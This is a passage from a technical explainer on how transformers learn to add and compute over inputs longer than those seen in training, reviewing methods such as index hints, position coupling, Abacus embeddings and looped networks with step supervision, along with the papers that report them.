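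It also helps to write down the groups and predicted scores before training, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did when comparing number bases, and to train from several random seeds. On the same test, almost a third of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's 12-bit networks made errors and the rest made none, so results from a single network can be misleading about the method. If a network fails one group and researchers add similar sums to its training data, they need a new group to test whether it can solve sums unlike those it was trained on.

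## Adding numbers far longer than those seen in training

A network that gets every five-digit sum right can still fail on eight-digit sums, even if it has learned all the rules for adding digits and carrying. It has to locate two digits before it can add them, and their positions are different in a longer sum.

### Finding the digits to add

Suppose a network trains on sums of up to five digits, with every number written lowest digit first. At the "=" sign, it has to look back for the two units digits. How far back they are depends on the length of the numbers:

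| | Five-digit sum | Eight-digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from "=" back to the second number's units digit | 5 | 8 |
| Tokens from "=" back to the first number's units digit | 11 | 17 |
| Tokens in the whole line | 18 | 27 |

If the network used the distances that work for five-digit numbers on 12345678+10203040, it would read the 2 in the millions place of the first number and the 3 in the thousands place of the second. It would add them correctly and write 5, but the units digit should be 8. It learns other distances from shorter training sums, but none of them fits eight-digit numbers. The last nine tokens are also at positions that never occurred in training. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for those positions are untrained. Shintani's networks failed when given an extra zero for the same reason.

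In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of error in networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits. Given 11 digits, the networks often added neighbouring digits instead of the correct ones. The researchers then rewrote the problems to put matching digits side by side, but this only moved the errors to neighbouring digits of the answer. In their main experiments, errors were about equally common with and without carries, so carrying was not the main obstacle.

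Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances are separate problems. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) tested distance alone by keeping every input at 256 tokens, so that every position was familiar. They trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays. The networks did well at the trained delays, but accuracy fell at others. Networks with no position code usually did best. Those with RoPE, the rotating code that many large language models use, did worst. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range the networks could handle, but less than proportionally.

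### Labelling the columns

The first problem has a fairly simple remedy. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) gave each short training input random positions, in increasing order, from a range long enough for the test inputs. This trains the network on high position numbers using only short inputs. Across 15 tasks, it raised test accuracy by 12% on average. The method doesn't indicate which digits belong together, though.

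Index hints, which are letters that mark the columns, help transformers add numbers longer than those seen in training. With hints, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. After writing "b" in the answer, the network can find the earlier b's and read the digit after each one, however far back they are. Zhou, Alon and colleagues drew the hints from an ordered list of 102 symbols, starting at a random point, so that short sums would train all of them. They combined the hints with reversed numbers, randomised positions and a position code called FIRE, which adjusts each attention score according to the distance between two tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale relative to the network's current position in the sequence. Without the hints, none of the four position codes they tried extended to longer sums.

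Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, put the column labels into the position code instead, which adds no tokens. Digits in the same column share a position number. With the answer reversed and zeros added to equalise the lengths, 653+49=702 might become:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

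To write the next digit, the network needs the two operand digits whose position number is one lower than the current token's. This rule is the same for eight-digit numbers as for five-digit ones. In training, position numbers start at a random value, so short sums train the network on the whole range of position numbers.

Cho and colleagues looked at the attention of a one-layer network with two heads that had trained on sums of up to five digits. On six-digit sums, one head attends to the two digits of the column to be written. The other attends to three digits in the column just finished, two from the operands and one from the answer. These are the five digits that the carry shortcut for reversed answers requires, and Ganesan's hand-set adder divides them between its heads in the same way. The researchers also prove that a network of this shape, with vectors of d numbers, can add numbers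 of up to

2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. Vectors of 37 numbers would be enough for 1,022 digits. By contrast, a one-layer network with no position information can't tell 123 from 321 when it writes the first digit of the answer. By their calculation, it could get at most 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, had nearly the same idea at the same time. Their Abacus embeddings number each digit by its place within its own number, again starting the count at a random number. The researchers wrote all numbers lowest digit first and added no zeros. They also used looped layers, applying the same block of layers more than once and adding the original input back in at each layer. The best version applied a block of eight layers twice and made half as many errors on longer sums as a network with 16 separate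 layers.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Exact match there | Targets in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE | 1–40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98%, best of 10 networks | Answer and its hints |
| Position coupling | 1–10 digits | 70 digits | Median over 95% | Answer alone |
| Position coupling | 1–30 digits | 200 digits | Median over 95% | Answer alone |
| Position coupling | 1–160 digits | 500 digits | Median over 95% | Answer alone |
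| Abacus embeddings, looped | 1–20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% on average | Answer alone |

Ten networks with index hints, which differed only in their random starting weights, all reached a training loss near zero and got the trained lengths right. At 100 digits, some were nearly perfect and two scored close to zero, so accuracy at the trained lengths did not show which networks would work on longer numbers. Changing the order of the training data also made a large difference, though some sets of starting weights did well with any order. McLeish and colleagues report much more consistent results across three runs with Abacus embeddings. Position coupling was reliable in small networks but slightly worse with six layers, and Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks find shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths.

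Long carry chains are rare even in random 200-digit sums, so a network that failed whenever a carry had to cross four or more columns would still score about 99%. The attention patterns suggest that trained networks use a local carry rule. If they do, the length of a chain shouldn't affect their accuracy, but these scores don't test that.

Models that use position coupling or Abacus embeddings are trained only on final answers, but someone who knows column addition has already lined up the columns for them. McLeish and colleagues suggest that lining up the columns is harder for a transformer than the addition itself. The results are good evidence that a network can learn digit and carry rules from short sums and apply them to very long ones, but they provide little evidence about whether it could discover the columns for itself.

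### Many numbers, with written totals

Labels alone are not enough when the number of operands can grow too. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained networks to add 2 to 10 numbers of 1 to 10 digits each. With position coupling and answers alone, exact match was close to zero on anything larger. To write one digit of the answer, such a network has to read a digit from every operand at once. The researchers saw this in the attention pattern of a network without column labels, where eleven operands produced eleven separate lines.

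They therefore added a scratchpad of running totals. For 57+48+96=201, the target is

000 > 750 > 501 > 102

which lists 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. Each total needs only the previous total and one more operand. Every token now has two position numbers, one for its column and one for the operand or total it belongs to.

With this step supervision, networks with two layers of two heads had a median accuracy of at least 90% over six runs at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy means roughly one error in 10,000 tokens. The same scratchpad with FIRE, or with no position code, barely reached 13 numbers of 12 digits. The written totals and the labels therefore both matter, because the totals keep each step small and the labels mark where to find the inputs for that step.

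A longer scratchpad did the same for multiplication. It first lists the product of one operand with each digit of the other and then adds these products one at a time. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78%. Without the scratchpad, no network learned to multiply even within the training range.

### Help from other tasks and from the network's own answers

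Two other studies from 2025 look for ways to reach longer problems without a scratchpad. *Extrapolation by Association* trains a network on two related tasks together, one with short inputs and the other with longer ones. The paper reports that, in three groups of artificial tasks, the network can then do the first task at the longer lengths too. It may be able to reuse the way it learned to keep track of positions in the second task's long inputs.

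Such transfer doesn't always happen. Nevermann and Gros trained networks on two kinds of copying with different delays. With RoPE position codes, adding the second task mostly hurt performance on the first at delays not seen in training. With the other position codes, it helped at delays moderately outside the training range and hurt at delays further outside it. When the two tasks' ranges of delays were far apart, training on both lowered accuracy on one task even at delays within its own training range.

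The other approach is for the network to produce its own training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), an ordinary transformer answers problems somewhat harder than those it has trained on, then trains on its own answers. The researchers filter out answers of a suspicious length and keep those that win a majority vote. They report very large gains over many rounds in the length of problems the network can solve. The targets are still final answers, but they may now be wrong, and errors can multiply from round to round, which the paper calls an "error avalanche". A majority vote removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it would not remove a mistake that every attempt shares, such as an incomplete carry rule.

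This method also changes what the final test measures. By the last round the network has trained on long problems, so its score reflects many small increases in length rather than one jump from short sums to long ones. Each increase has to succeed often enough for the next to start from mostly correct answers.

### Which procedures extend to any length

A transformer with fixed weights and no position code already defines an output for inputs of any length. The question is which tasks lead training to weights that are right at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose an answer based on RASP-L, a small programming language for what transformers do easily. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer. The language has no loops and allows only limited use of positions. Their conjecture is that a transformer is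 likely to extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. One transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express how it does so.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets the conditions, since the network only has to add 1 to its last output and check whether it has reached the end. A network trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect at 100. No one has found a RASP-L program for addition in the ordinary format, so as far as anyone knows it fails the second condition. Index hints change this by letting the network search for a matching symbol instead of calculating with positions. The conjecture is only about which tasks will work, and does not extend to whether trained networks contain the program.

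Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned a version of the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers with room for n tokens that do the task correctly on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is as simple as possible, to within 1/n. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes the sum, over all heads and positions j, of

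|p(1)ᵀ Kᵀ Q p(j)|²

where p(j) is the vector for position j, and K and Q are the matrices that attention uses for matching. This term penalises a head for attending to distant tokens merely because of where they are.

The theorem says when this learner must succeed. Once n is large enough, its choice is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, and its complexity stays bounded, exactly when a single idealised transformer can do the task at every length under two restrictions:

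- Its position vectors repeat after a fixed number of tokens.
- Any further preference for particular positions depends only on the distance between two tokens, and disappears beyond a fixed distance.

These restrictions rule out the direct way of matching columns in unlabelled addition. In an n-digit sum, the network has to look back n tokens for one digit and 2n+1 for the other. As n grows, both distances exceed any fixed limit, and repeating position vectors can't distinguish columns that are a whole period apart. Some less direct procedure might still satisfy the restrictions.

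An ordinary transformer can still store which positions match at every length up to some limit, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why that doesn't help with longer inputs. Raising the limit requires a larger network or larger weights, so a learner that prefers simple solutions is unlikely to extend the solution to longer inputs. With index hints, the network needs to look only at matching letters and their neighbours, but a fixed list of letters eventually runs out. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a newer version of the theory in which the vocabulary can grow with the inputs.

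The guarantee doesn't specify how large n has to be, and ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest network that fits. The ten networks with index hints had the same design, data and near-perfect training scores, yet the length of numbers they could add varied widely. A theory of what the simplest solution does can't explain this variation.

### Repeating a step as often as the problem needs

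If a task has no short program without loops, the network can be given a loop. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the network applies the same block more times to longer problems. The loss still covers only the final answer, but training also supplies the number of steps, which depends on the problem. On a set of tasks that included addition, this network did better than the ordinary designs it was compared with.

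Unlabelled addition is still not easy for looped transformers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still uses binary addition as its main test, with training on fewer than 20 digits and tests on 20 to 60. Those lengths are far below the 500 decimal digits that position coupling reached in 2024.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, combined a loop with training targets for every step. Their problems are chains of small calculations modulo 23. A problem might state that x7=20, x42=2 and x88=6, then define x23 as x7+x42, x91 as x42+x88, and x101 as x23×x91. The network has to find every value, and the last three here are 22, 8 and 15. It is trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. A problem counts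 as solved only if every value is right.

Finding the inputs to a step is easier here than in addition because each variable has its own token, which works like an index hint. Training problems draw variable names at random from all 128, so larger problems contain no unfamiliar names, but they do contain more calculations that depend on one another.

The full design has four parts:

- **A loop that grows with the problem.** The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions is proportional to the depth of the problem, the longest run of calculations that depend on one another.
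- **Targets at every repetition.** After repetition t, the loss covers the value of every variable with a depth of t or less. In the example, x7 has a depth of 1, x23 of 2 and x101 of 3.
- **A return to symbols.** After each repetition, the network converts its internal vectors into discrete symbols and back into vectors, so that small inaccuracies can't build up.
- **Practice with errors.** During training, the researchers corrupt some of the intermediate values at random, so the network has to learn to repair them.

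The second part makes this step supervision, although the network never writes its steps out. In symbols, that part of the loss is

Σ(t) Σ(i: depth(i) ≤ t) ℓ(W·E(i,t), value(i))

where E(i,t) is the vector for variable i after t repetitions, W is a matrix that reads a value from it, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The researchers compared six kinds of training:

| Design | Targets for intermediate values | Result |
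|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | Failed on all but small problems |
| Loop with a fixed number of repetitions | None | Slightly better |
| Written steps | In the text | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, good at 40, then a rapid decline |
| Loop that grows with depth | At every repetition | Better than written steps, with a slow decline on larger problems |
| The same, with a return to symbols | At every repetition | Much better on larger problems |
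| The same, with practice on errors | At every repetition | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

### A circuit for one repetition

Altabaa and colleagues then analysed a network with the first three parts and a block of two layers. They chose it from networks trained with several random seeds because it solved 99.98% of the larger test problems. To see how it calculates, they added an equation such as x91+x88+x55=x30 to the end of a problem and changed one name or value at a time.

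At the position of x30, eight of the 16 heads in the first layer collect the names of the three variables. Ten heads in the second layer use these names to find where each variable was calculated and copy its value. The last feed-forward layer then adds the values modulo 23, so 7, 15 and 3 give 2 (25 − 23). It uses waves to do this, as the networks for modular addition do. A three-dimensional Fourier analysis shows that the strongest remaining signals depend on the sum of the three values, like cos(2πk(x+y+z)/23). The lookup resembles the one that Exoo and colleagues found in a network trained on answers alone.

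In a test on 23,000 examples with 128 variables, the researchers counted 40 errors. Thirty came from addition, nine from attention to the wrong name and one from copying the wrong value. So the lookup remains accurate on problems four times the training size, and more errors come from the arithmetic.

The researchers found evidence for this circuit by changing the inputs and analysing the weights. They did not remove heads or replace the heads' output, so the evidence that these heads carry the names and values is stronger than the evidence that the network depends on them. The added equations also contain only sums, so they do not show how the network multiplies.

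### How much the targets explain

The experiments don't establish that the intermediate targets caused the jump from failure to success, because the first looped network with targets also had a loop that grows with depth. The looped network without targets used a fixed number of repetitions, which may be too few for a deep problem. The experiments didn't include a network whose loop grows with depth but whose loss covers only the final values. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports an improvement from that combination on other tasks, so the growing loop may account for part of the gain here too.

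The later gains are easier to attribute to specific changes. The last three designs all have the growing loop and the targets, so the return to symbols and the practice with errors must also have contributed. Practice with errors helped only when the block had four layers instead of two. The researchers chose each design's settings by their average score on tests that included the larger problems, so all of the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on a fresh test.

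The network solves one level of the problem per repetition because the loss requires it to, so it didn't discover this order itself. It did learn its own way to look up variables and add modulo 23, which the loss doesn't specify. But the conversion back to symbols stores names and values separately, which may have made it easier to learn a circuit that copies first one and then the other.
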